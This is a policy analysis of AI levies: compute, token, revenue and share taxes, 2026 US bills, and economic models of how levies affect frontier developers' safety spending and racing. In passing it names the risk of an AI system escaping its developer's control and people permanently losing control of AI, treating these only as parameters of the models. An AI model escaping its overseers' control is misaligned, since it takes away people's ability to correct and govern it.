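A levy's base, rate and recipient should depend on its purpose. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) give three reasons to tax AI, which are to discourage harmful activity, to redistribute its gains and costs, and to pay for oversight. A levy meant to discourage an activity should fall on it as directly as possible, at a rate high enough to change decisions. A levy that pays inspectors' salaries works best on something stable and easy to measure, at a rate too low to change anyone's plans.

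*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a survey from Vanderbilt University, sorts the options into taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and their products, and automation by employers, plus general reforms such as a higher corporate income tax. A higher corporate income tax would miss the companies that matter most for safety, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax, whatever the rate. To reach them, a levy has to fall on their hardware, training, output, sales or shares.

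### What the levy falls on

| Base | Who can measure it | Who pays first | Who probably bears the cost | Main ways to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Customs officers, local assessors, electricity companies | Chip importers, data-centre operators | Developers that rent computing power, then their customers | Building abroad |
| Training operations | Cloud companies and developers | Developers | Investors and customers | Training abroad or just under a threshold |
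| Tokens sold | Developers, with cloud companies as a check | Developers | Users | Under-reporting, or running an open model in-house |
| Revenue | Tax authorities, from company accounts | Developers | Customers and investors | Relabelling sales or routing them through an affiliate |
| Shares | Tax authorities, from share registers | Developers, by issuing new shares | Existing shareholders, including employees | Moving the company abroad |

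A levy on hardware can fall on the stock, meaning the chips and buildings a company owns, or on their use. A chip that rents for $2 an hour earns $17,520 if it runs all year, so a 2% levy on use collects about $350. A flat fee of $350 per chip collects the same amount, but if the chip is idle half the time, the levy on use collects only $175 while the flat fee still collects $350. A levy on the stock therefore discourages companies from buying chips but not from running the ones they own, and officials only have to count the chips to collect it. A levy on use makes every extra hour more expensive, but officials need records of what the chips did.

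Electricity charges already come in both forms. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Ohio's regulator requires large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they contract for, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The Ohio charge is a price for electricity supply, not a tax, but it works like a levy on the stock because a data centre cannot lower it by switching machines off.

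Hardware is hard to hide, but companies can choose which country to put it in. It is also an imprecise base for a levy, because the same building may train a frontier model and store personal photographs. If the levy falls only on purchases of cloud computing, a large developer can escape it by building its own data centres. Many American governments currently give tax breaks for hardware instead of taxing it. Ramzanali lists sales tax exemptions, property tax reductions and accelerated write-offs of equipment among those that help to fund the AI boom. Withdrawing one of these might be the simplest hardware levy, because the ordinary tax is already defined in law and has people to collect it.

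A levy on training operations is a closer match if the danger comes from training more capable models. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, note that large cloud companies already record how much computing power a customer uses and whether the job is training or inference (running a finished model to answer users). Officials could use those records to tax only training.

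The number of operations needed to train a given model keeps falling, and the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* points out that this shrinks the base of a compute tax. If a new method halves the operations needed, the developer pays half as much tax for a model that is just as dangerous. A law could correct for this. The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, covers models trained with at least 10^25 operations and requires the Treasury to adjust that number every year as methods improve. But officials would then have to estimate the progress of techniques that developers keep secret.

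A threshold also gives developers an incentive to stop just below it, for example at 9.9 × 10^25 operations if the levy starts at 10^26. Taxing every operation removes that incentive, but it also taxes the many companies that adapt somebody else's model. Faivre and Cen warn that these companies might then use the model as it comes and skip beneficial further training, some of which would be safety training.

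A token is the unit of text, often a word or part of a word, that a language model reads and writes. Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on tokens at the point of sale. At a rate of 10%, a developer that bills a user $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The tax would apply only to sales to final consumers by companies above a revenue threshold, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. Its main attraction is that the government where the user is located would collect it. Moving the servers to a low-tax country would not help the developer avoid the tax, and countries with no AI industry could collect it too.

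Representative Greg Casar, who has introduced a token tax in the House, argues in The American Prospect that AI companies already track usage because they bill large customers for it. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, is less confident, and asks in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) how anyone would identify a single token. His doubt is reasonable, because the number of tokens in a sentence depends on the model and the language. A fixed charge per token would tax the same sentence more heavily in some languages than in others, so Irwin and colleagues want separate rates for different kinds of model and language.

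Irwin and colleagues also expect developers to cheat. Only the developer sees the whole process, including reasoning steps that the user never reads, so it could overstate the count to its customers and understate it to the tax authority. They would have the cloud company that runs the model check the count against its own records. If that failed, the developer would pay a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, much as Norway uses standard values in taxation. As a last resort, auditors would examine the model's inner workings. The first two methods are unsolved research problems, so a government that adopted the tax now would need the third, which is the hardest to write into law because it exposes trade secrets. When a developer owns the cloud that runs its model, the cloud company's check is no longer independent.

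A business can also avoid the tax by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own chips. Nobody sells any tokens, so there is nothing to tax. Casar's bill addresses this by charging the business that runs the model, but only if it uses the model to cut workforce costs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). To apply the charge, officials would have to prove why a company employed fewer people.

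A token tax's larger gap for safety is that it mostly misses training. A developer could train a hazardous model, test it privately for a year and owe nothing on it until the developer started selling access. A levy on revenue has the same gap, but is much easier to collect because companies already keep audited accounts. Casar's bill calculates the levy both ways and charges the higher amount. He told the *New York Times* that this would stop companies from lowering what they owe by redefining a token.

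With a levy on revenue, the dispute is over what counts as an AI sale rather than what counts as a token. An office software company could call its AI assistant free and charge the whole price for the software. Faivre and Cen suggest relying on companies' own marketing, so that a company that advertises an AI product pays as an AI company. This might also discourage exaggerated claims, although companies could respond by playing down the AI in their advertising. Casar's bill counts certain transactions with related companies, which makes it harder to avoid the levy by selling cheaply to an affiliate that then charges customers the full price.

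Whether customers or investors bear a levy on sales depends on what untaxed alternatives customers have. If every supplier pays 2%, a service that cost $100 may rise to almost $102. If customers can switch to an untaxed open-weight model, the developer may have to keep its price at $100 and absorb the $2. Higher prices are a fault if the aim is to make developers pay, but Faivre and Cen point out that a corrective tax works partly by raising prices, which leads customers to buy less of the harmful product.

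Sanders's bill would collect shares instead of money. Any company with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI would issue enough new shares for the government to own half of it. If a company has 100 million shares, it issues another 100 million to the Treasury, and an investor who held 10% of the company then holds 5%. The company gives up no cash, so it can meet the levy even if it has no profits. Whenever it issued more shares later, including to its employees, it would owe the government an equal number. A company that issued too few shares to the government would owe shares as if the rate were 60%, or 150 million in this example.

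The bill includes several rules against avoidance. Buying back shares would not reduce the amount due. A foreign company that took over an American AI company would count as American if the American company's shareholders ended up with more than half of it, unless it did substantial business in its home country. Large buyers would report their purchases from each AI business, so officials could compare the buyers' figures with the sellers'. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate its AI business, and the government would take half of the AI business only.

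The bill's reach is harder to defend. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) notes that the bill covers data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics as well as companies that sell AI models. A manufacturer of warehouse robots could lose half its shares even if it has never trained a frontier model. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* supports taxes paid in shares, arguing that they can finance public programmes, reduce inequality and give the public some control over the economy, which no cash levy offers.

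### How much it takes

The same levy rate can raise very different sums depending on what it is applied to. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour, and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69.4 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. A 2% levy on the run collects $2.8 million. A 2% levy on a developer with $40 billion of yearly revenue collects $800 million, almost 300 times as much. To raise $800 million from the training run, the government would need a rate of about 576%.

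Developers also run experiments and train several models a year, so the true gap would be smaller. Even so, a levy on training is a poor way to raise large sums at a modest rate. A levy on revenue is a much better way to pay for oversight. The $28 million that the administration requested for the US testing centre in 2027 is 0.07% of $40 billion.

*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Casar's bill starts at 2% of the value of the tokens or 3% of revenue. For a developer with $40 billion of taxable revenue, 3% is $1.2 billion. The 2% token rate would raise more only if the developer's tokens were worth over $60 billion, as might happen if it gave away much of its service. The bill is therefore likely to work as a revenue tax for most sales. Both rates rise when unemployment exceeds 5%, so what a developer owes would depend on the job market and not on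 how dangerous its models were.

A corrective tax on a risk equals the probability of harm to others multiplied by the size of that harm. For example, if a training run of 10^26 operations could cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, the tax on that run would be $10 trillion multiplied by the probability of the catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe | Corrective tax on the run | Tax per chip-hour, on top of the $2 rent |
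|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 million | $0.14 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | $1.44 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $14.40 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $144 |

At 1 in 100,000, the tax raises the cost of the run from $139 million to $239 million. A rich developer would probably pay, though it might drop some less promising runs. At 1 in 1,000, the tax is 72 times the cost of the run. That would effectively ban the run for almost everyone, but a developer that expected the new model to earn more than $10 billion could still go ahead, leaving the government with $10 billion against a possible loss of $10 trillion.

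The strongest argument for such a tax is that it can charge developers in advance for the full expected harm, including the part that lawsuits cannot recover because it exceeds what a developer owns.

The rate, however, depends on a probability that nobody knows. An official who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 would set a tax 100 times as high as one who thinks it is 1 in 100,000, and no past catastrophe shows who is right. Faivre and Cen call such estimates inherently speculative. For the dangers of large models, they instead consider taxes on unusually high profits, which they acknowledge raise money without pricing any particular risk. Some companies may also treat a tax as permission. A developer that has paid $100 million for a dangerous run may feel that it owes the public nothing more, although it has done nothing to make the run safer.

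Another weakness of a uniform rate is that two developers that use the same number of operations owe the same tax, even if only one protects its model from theft. The levy discourages large runs but doesn't reward care unless the law gives a discount for precautions that officials can verify.

### Who receives it

The money can go into the general budget, where legislators decide each year how to spend it, or the law can earmark it for a stated purpose. American bills and proposals from 2026 would use the money for many purposes, but rarely for safety work.

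| Proposal | What it would tax | Stated use of the money | Reserved for AI safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casar's House bill | Token value or AI revenue, whichever gives the higher tax | Creating jobs | None |
| Sanders's Senate bill | Half of each AI company's shares | Payments to the public, health care, education, housing | None |
| Senator Schatz's draft | AI companies' revenue | Hiring people whose jobs have gone | None announced |
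| Senator Warren's plan | AI companies, partly by data-centre energy use | Workers | None announced |
| Senator Wyden's plan | A new excise tax linked to data centres | Partly, workers who lose jobs to AI | None announced |
| Senator Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Contributions from technology companies | Workers, infrastructure, environmental damage | None announced |
| Gabriel Weinberg's token tax | Tokens | Workers who lose jobs to AI | None announced |

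Casar's bill, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act (2026), went to two House committees on 6 August. All its revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration, according to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the legislation-tracking service PRIA. The agency would make grants for jobs in areas such as housing and child care, and up to a fifth of the fund could pay for job training each year. The bill also authorises $20 million a year for government statisticians to study AI's effects on work.

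Kumaresan (2026) reports in *AI Tax Coming?* that the tax rate in Schatz's draft rises with revenue and that companies could not deduct the tax from their other taxes. Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposes in *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now* that the government begin collecting immediately and decide later how to help displaced workers. Osmonbekov reports that his company is willing to pay 10%.

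One reason for the focus on jobs is the government's own income. About three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to Ramzanali, who takes the figure from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood. Irwin and colleagues reproduce Korinek and Lockwood's formula for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of GDP:

(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

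where *α* is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital and *ε* measures how strongly taxable work shrinks in response to taxation. If *ε* is 0.5 and capital's share rises from 40% to 80%, the maximum falls from 46% of GDP to 18%. Governments facing such a loss would want AI levies to pay for pensions and hospitals, and safety research would have to compete with those.

Sanders's fund could pay out 5% of its value each year. But no payout could force it to sell its shares, and shares in companies without profits may bring in little cash, so the first payments could be small. The bill also offers a way to promote safety through votes. A seven-member commission would manage the shares and put representatives on each company's board, with public safety among its goals. These representatives could lawfully put safety ahead of the company's profits.

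The bill may prevent the commission from using its half of the votes at every frontier developer to solve the collective action problem. As an owner of all the companies, the commission could ask them to test for longer at the same time. But the bill forbids it from using its votes to coordinate how rival companies compete, and a joint delay in releasing models might well break that rule. A court may never decide the question, because the bill was unlikely to become law when its text appeared in June, according to *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* (Mollenkamp, 2026).

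The levies that do reserve money for safety are academic proposals, such as insurance fees and tax penalties that would fund research. An older American levy, cited by Faivre and Cen, shows how one might work in practice. Tobacco companies pay fees towards their own regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress sets the total for the year, and the agency divides it among manufacturers and importers, largely by market share.

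A testing institute could use the same method. Suppose it needs $28 million and three developers have revenues of $40 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion. They would pay $14 million, $10.5 million and $3.5 million. Nobody has to estimate the harm from AI or guess how much a given rate will raise, and the institute's income doesn't fall when training becomes more efficient. The levy is also too small to affect what the developers train. The main danger is that an agency whose income comes from a few companies may become reluctant to offend them. A fixed total reduces this danger, because the agency gains nothing when the industry grows.

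Earmarking protects the money if a government loses interest in safety. A fee that went straight to the US centre, for example, would make the centre less dependent on Congress's yearly budgets. But earmarked money is hard to move when needs change. A law that reserved the money for testing language models could leave too little for protecting them from theft.

Earmarking suits a small, stable fee better than a corrective tax. As the Tax Policy Center notes, a tax that sharply reduces an activity also reduces its revenue. If a high tax on training led developers to cancel half their runs, it would be working as intended, but a research programme funded by it would lose about half its income.

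### The case against taxing computing power

The most common objection is that a levy on computing power would slow a technology that could make people richer. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* argues that taxing each unit of computation could slow innovation, reduce productivity gains and weaken American competitiveness. Writers from the Tax Foundation argue more generally in Fortune (2026) that good taxes have low rates and broad bases and do not penalise investment, and that speculation about the future of work is no reason to abandon those principles.

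The economics behind this is sound but incomplete. A tax on a tool raises businesses' costs before they have produced anything, and it falls on good uses as well as bad ones. A hospital that uses AI to read scans would pay the same rate as a company that uses it to produce spam. According to PYMNTS, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford suggests that it could be more effective to fix the existing tax system, under which a company that replaces workers with machines pays less tax.

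Most of these critics are answering people who want to protect jobs. The economist Simon Johnson, quoted in a Cato Institute article against AI taxes (2026), thinks a compute tax is worth considering because it would slow automation. Critics can fairly reply that slower automation also means slower growth, but that reply is weaker against a tax on a danger to other people. Economists who dislike taxes on business inputs generally accept taxes on externalities such as pollution. A critic of a safety levy has to argue either that the danger is small or that computing power is a bad measure of it. The second argument is stronger, because efficient training can produce a dangerous model with little computing power.

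The objection that a levy would slow innovation is strong against high rates but weak against a small fee that pays for inspectors. A 2% levy on a chip that rents for $2 an hour would raise the price to $2.04. It seems very unlikely that four cents an hour would make a developer abandon a promising model or take more care with it. A corrective tax of $144 an hour would certainly slow innovation, as its designers would intend.

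Irwin and colleagues take the objection seriously and cite evidence that tax rates affect where inventors and innovative companies choose to work. They would exempt small companies and sales between businesses, and phase the tax in only once AI profits reached transformative levels. They also argue that a tax on final consumption, unlike a tax on capital, leaves the incentive to invest intact. The delay makes sense for a levy that replaces lost income tax, but less so for a safety levy, because a developer may train a dangerous model years before making large profits.

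Competition between countries is the harder problem. If only one country taxes training, developers can train elsewhere, and the taxing country loses both the revenue and any control over the work. A tax charged where customers live is harder to escape, but other governments may retaliate. When European countries taxed digital services, which mostly came from American companies, the United States threatened tariffs. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries could resist such pressure better than one alone. They cite the European Union's privacy and AI laws as evidence, though neither took money from American companies as openly as a tax would.

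Opponents are also trying to rule out such levies before any legislature passes one. Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxing Bias* (2025) describes a model law that the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of state legislators and companies, adopted in July 2025. The law would bar states from adopting tax policies that unfairly disadvantage AI. A state that enacted it would probably have to defend even a small safety fee against the claim that the fee singled out AI developers.

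## Whether a levy makes developers safer

A levy could make developers safer in two ways. It raises the price of computing power, which may change how much developers buy and what they use it for, and its revenue can pay for safety work. A government could produce either effect without the other, by taxing chips and spending the money on roads, or by funding safety research from a fee too small to affect developers' decisions. The evidence on both effects comes from economic models, not from levies in operation.

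### Dearer computing power

In the race model of Jensen et al., each developer buys computing power at a price *r* per unit and divides it between performance, which helps it to win, and safety. All the developers choose at the same time. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, so one with twice the performance of its only rival wins two times in three. The winner gets a prize worth 1, but only if nobody causes a disaster. After a disaster there is no prize, and each developer suffers a loss *d*. Each developer therefore tries to maximise

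(chance of no disaster × its chance of winning) − (chance of disaster × *d*) − *r* × (computing power bought)

Two equations turn computing power into results:

performance = *B* × (computing power for performance)^*β*

safety = *A* × (computing power for safety)^*α* ÷ performance^*θ*

Safety here is the odds against a developer causing a disaster, so a safety of 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 10% chance of a disaster. *A* and *B* measure how productive the two kinds of work are.

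The exponents are elasticities, meaning that each gives the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1%. If *β* is 0.5, for example, 1% more computing power devoted to performance raises it by about 0.5%. The most important elasticity is *θ*, because each 1% of extra performance lowers the odds of safety by about *θ*%. *θ* is high if stronger systems are much harder to make safe. It may be zero or negative for products such as self-driving cars, which people will not buy unless they are safe.

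When the developers are identical, Jensen et al. find that making computing power more expensive raises safety if and only if *θ* > *α*/*β*. To see why, suppose a higher price leads each developer to buy 1% less computing power for safety work and 1% less for performance work. The cut in safety work lowers the odds of safety by *α*%. The cut in performance work lowers performance by *β*%, which raises the odds of safety by *θ* × *β*%. Safety improves overall if *θ* × *β* > *α*, which is equivalent to *θ* > *α*/*β*. The paper's introduction states the condition the other way round, but its equations and results support this version.

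In the following example, *α* and *β* are both 0.5, so the dividing line is *θ* = 1. Two developers each start with a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a higher price makes them halve both kinds of computing power.

| | *θ* = 2 | *θ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Less safety work multiplies the odds of safety by | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Lower performance multiplies them by | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| Combined effect on the odds | 1.41 | 0.84 |
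| Each developer's chance of causing a disaster | falls from 10% to 7.3% | rises from 10% to 11.7% |
| Chance of at least one disaster | falls from 19% to 14% | rises from 19% to 22% |

Real developers would probably not cut both kinds of work equally. Jensen et al. therefore let each developer choose its own split and numerically computed the Nash equilibrium, where no developer gains by changing only its own choice. The condition held at all the values they tested.

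They don't estimate *θ*, and little research exists on how safety grows with computing power. They cite a finding that helpfulness and harmlessness in language models improve at similar rates as the models grow. If *α* and *β* are about equal, making computing power more expensive improves safety when a 1% gain in performance lowers the odds of safety by more than 1%. That seems plausible for dangers that grow with ability, such as a system escaping its developer's control. It is less plausible for everyday faults, which customers punish. A levy could therefore make catastrophes less likely while making chatbots less reliable.

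A small levy would have little effect in either direction. If a 2% levy cut both kinds of computing power by 2%, each developer's 10% chance of disaster would become 9.9% in the first case and just over 10% in the second.

A levy on the winner's revenue works in a similar way in this model. If the government takes 20% of the prize, each developer weighs its costs against a prize of 0.8 instead of 1. This has the same effect as raising both the price of computing power and the loss from a disaster by 25%. Because the loss from a disaster is larger relative to the prize, this levy gives developers an extra reason for care that a levy on chips does not.

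### When only some developers pay

A levy may miss some developers because they are abroad or legally exempt as small companies. Jensen et al. study a closely related case, in which one developer gets a discount. If a levy doubles the price for every developer except one, the exempt developer pays half as much as its rivals, which matches the half-price discount in most of Jensen et al.'s examples.

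The result depends on which developer gets the discount. Suppose one developer gets twice as much performance as its rival from the same computing power. When *θ* is moderately high, the outcome is safer if this stronger developer gets the discount, because a bigger lead reduces the pressure on it and lets it do more safety work. A discount for the weaker developer narrows the gap, and both then do less safety work in order to compete. When *θ* is higher still, the safest policy is no discount for anyone. When *θ* is low and either developer can cause a disaster, it is better to give the weaker one the discount, because a wider gap would push the weaker developer to do less safety work.

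If stronger systems are much harder to make safe, that is a reason not to exempt smaller developers that have a real chance of catching up. Exempting companies that only adapt someone else's model should matter much less.

Exempting the more careful developer is not reliably better either, as the model's results on subsidies showed, and the outcome depends partly on what "careful" means. If it means thinking that safety is hard to achieve, favouring the careful developer helps when the difference in beliefs is large enough and only the winner can cause a disaster. If it means expecting to lose more from a disaster, favouring the rival is often better, because a reckless developer feels less pressure to cut safety when it is ahead, while the careful one cuts little even when it is behind.

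If one developer's discount is so large that its price approaches zero, however, the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100%, because nobody can compete with that developer and it can spend freely on safety. A levy doesn't change the exempt developer's own price, so reaching this outcome would take a very large subsidy. The result doesn't hold if the developer wants a more powerful system for its own sake and not just to win.

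These findings are patterns that appeared at selected values and have not been proved mathematically. The model includes computing power but not staff or data. Its developers cannot enter or leave the race, so it can't show whether a levy would drive a company abroad.

### Who gives up computing power for safety research

If the revenue pays for more safety research, that research will need chips that customers or capability research would otherwise have used. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks which of those two uses should be reduced. In the model, a regulator sets the shares directly, without taxes or prices. The answer still matters for choosing what to levy, because a levy on sales mainly reduces customer use, while a levy on training reduces capability research.

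The model describes one developer during a "takeoff", a period of very fast progress. The takeoff begins with an AI that can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed it takes 18 months, and the developer's computing power doubles every six months. The developer starts by using 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers.

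The 50/5/45 split is an assumption. Gan compares it with figures from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research computing in one week of 2026. In the first half of that year, serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on computing power.

In the model, risk builds up each month that a powerful AI system is in use, and each gain in ability adds more risk, however slowly it comes. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later risk by the same proportion. The regulator tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe, defined as people permanently losing control of AI. The regulator may not deprive customers of more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff, about two months' worth, or delay any stage of progress by more than 12 months.

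Shifting computing power to safety slows progress if it comes from capability research, but not if it comes from customers. Slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up. It also means more months of exposure and a longer wait for the finished system. The table compares the two sources when safety already has 14.8% of computing power and gets one percentage point more. It measures risk by cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk over the whole takeoff. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a 75% chance of catastrophe.

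| | Taken from customers | Taken from capability research, if customers can later use all the freed computing power | Taken from capability research, if they can use none of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in cumulative hazard | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Services lost, as % of those during the takeoff | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Cut in hazard for each 1% of services lost | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.035 |

Whether it does less harm to take computing power from customers or from capability research depends on how many of the research chips customers can use once the takeoff ends and research no longer needs them. If customers can use all of them, their share jumps from 45% to 95%. They then lose a great deal with each month of delay, so taking computing power from customers during the takeoff does less harm. If they can use no more than their original 45%, they lose little from delay, and taking it from capability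 research does less harm. The two options do equal harm when customers can use 63.5%, which is Gan's threshold.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If the regulator may reduce customers' services by 34.5% instead of 11.5%, the threshold rises above 100%, so capability research is the better source of computing power however much customers can use. The same is true if capability research starts with more than 64% of computing power. If safety research is only a tenth as productive, the threshold falls to 38%, and customers should give up computing power even if they can't use any more later.

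Gan thinks Anthropic's accounts point to capability research, because at least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went on something other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users, internal use and safety work, so capability research's share could be below 64%. If Gan is right, a levy meant to free chips for safety research should fall on training rather than sales.

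If the regulator takes computing power only from customers and holds the shares constant, it can raise safety research's share to 14.8%, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. The best schedule Gan found lowers the chance to 51%. It starts with more than a third of computing power in safety research and returns to 5% once capability is halfway to its endpoint. Early research protects against all the later danger, and customers lose less at the start, when models are weaker and chips are fewer. Cutting capability research as well would improve the result by less than one percentage point.

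When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the best schedule lowers it to 14%. In both cases, the schedule removes about half of the cumulative hazard. The lower-risk result is not independent support for the policy, because he scales all the risks down together and keeps the effect of safety research the same.

All these figures depend on assumed risks and assume a single regulated developer. The 75% risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group judged that strict safety rules could reduce it to 40%. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and uses it to calculate how productive safety research must be. If the pause reduced the risk only to 50%, the risk under the best schedule would be 58% instead of 51%. If safety research were a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers stayed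 the same, the chance of catastrophe at full speed would be 98%, and a constant safety share of 14.5% would lower it by only about one percentage point. Gan represents rivals only through the 12-month limit on delay and assumes that the developer has no aims of its own.

The extra research would also cost far more than a small fee could raise. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. Raising the share of that spending devoted to safety from 5% to 14.8% would cost about $540 million a quarter, or $2.2 billion a year. That is nearly twice what Casar's 3% levy would raise from a developer with $40 billion of revenue.

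### What competition changes

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers in the same takeoff, each choosing how much of its computing power to devote to capability research. A catastrophe caused by any of them destroys the value of all three. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year lead over two rivals who are level with each other raises it from a third to 55%.

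A racing developer gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but considers only part of the danger its speed creates, so it accepts another month of delay only if that cuts cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. If one rule set the same research share for all three developers, they would together gain from a month of delay that cut cumulative hazard by as little as 0.0025.

Without such a rule, each developer in the model puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under the best common rule, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%. Gan set the strength of the competition to produce the 50% figure, so it is an input to the model rather than a finding.

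The important result for a levy is that developers respond to extra safety work by racing harder. The table shows the effect of requiring every developer to give safety a larger share.

| Safety's share | Capability research, when racing | Chance of catastrophe, when racing | Chance under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

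More safety knowledge makes slowing down less valuable, so each developer speeds up, which cancels part of the safety gain. The model probably exaggerates this reaction at 25%, where capability research takes all the remaining computing power and customers get none. That outcome is possible only because the model leaves out income from sales, which a real company would need. Even so, Gan's single-developer model probably overstates what the same spending would achieve in a race.

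Slowing only one developer also achieves much less than slowing all three. If one cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. A levy that fell on one developer and made it stop almost all its capability research would be limited in the same way.

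The model contains no levy, but its figures suggest how large one would have to be. Each month a racing developer gains is worth about 2.75% of its expected final value, mostly because it improves the developer's chance of winning. At the pace of the common rule, the extra danger the developer takes into account reduces that gain by less than 0.1% of expected final value. To hold developers to that pace, a levy would have to take about 2.7% of expected final value for each month gained. For a developer that expects to be worth $1 trillion, that is about $27 billion for each month gained.

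### Relabelling, and paying to carry on

A levy would work better if it fell only on capability work. The equations of Jensen et al. imply that a higher price for performance work alone makes identical developers safer whenever *θ* is above zero, a much weaker condition than *θ* > *α*/*β*. But a developer could then avoid the levy by calling its capability work safety research. Neither Jensen et al. nor Gan models this kind of avoidance. Gan assumes that the regulator can see what each chip is doing and enforce the shares it sets.

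If a regulator requires Gan's 14.8% for safety but the developer spends the additional 9.8 percentage points on capability research labeled as safety, real safety research stays at 5% and capability research rises from 50% to 59.8%. The takeoff then lasts 17 months instead of 18 by Gan's formula, and the chance of catastrophe is above 75% instead of 57.7%. The requirement has increased the risk and taken more than a fifth of customers' computing power.

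Gan also models genuine safety research that advances capability as a side effect. If it advances capability a fifth as much as the same amount of capability research would, the chance of catastrophe with a constant safety share of 14.5% rises only from 58.1% to 58.7%. In this model, a side effect of that size is less dangerous than research that produces no safety knowledge at all.

The companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) says that officials enforcing a minimum safety share would have to check how the developer classifies its computing power and what safety research it publishes. Outsiders can judge from published research whether the work concerns safety, but not how much computing power it took. The company's own records may not show this either. Anthropic, for example, plans its computing power as a single pool rather than job by job, and its 6% estimate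 for safety relies on best-effort labels.

A higher levy gives developers more reason to relabel. Few would do so to avoid four cents per chip-hour, but at $14.40, the rate for a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, a false label would save a developer seven times the rent of the chip.

The models also leave out developers that pay the levy and carry on as before. Jensen et al. assume the prize has a fixed value, but in a real race the expected prize can grow. If it doubles while a levy raises the price of computing power by 50%, computing power becomes cheaper relative to the prize, and developers have reason to buy more of it.

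Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure quadrupled in the year to the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, a 50% levy on this spending would have raised its costs as much as three and a half months of growth. Anthropic was among the fastest-growing developers, and its investors might have refused to pay for both the growth and the levy. If they had agreed, the levy would have raised a lot of money for safety research without slowing the company.

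## Requiring developers to test their models

A law that requires developers to test their models makes each one contribute its share to safety in kind, by hiring testers, giving them computing time and opening its records to an auditor. Other developers can learn from published results which faults to look for in their own models.

A testing requirement creates two problems that a levy on revenue does not. Officials can easily check that a developer has paid a $20 million levy, but a developer required to spend $20 million on testing can choose tests it knows its model will pass. The law therefore has to specify what counts as a test and who judges the result. The second problem is that thorough testing costs a small company about as much as a large one. Testing that costs $20 million a year takes 1% of revenue from a developer that earns $2 billion, but only 0.03% from one that earns $65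 billion.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is the most detailed American attempt to deal with both problems. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill builds on the safety provisions of the draft that he and Trahan released in June. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules and supervise the auditors.

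### Which developers have to test

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model at release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
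| Large frontier developer | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish a safety plan and follow it; hire an auditor every year; register; send officials regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Hire a licensed organisation to assess continuously whether the precautions are good enough |

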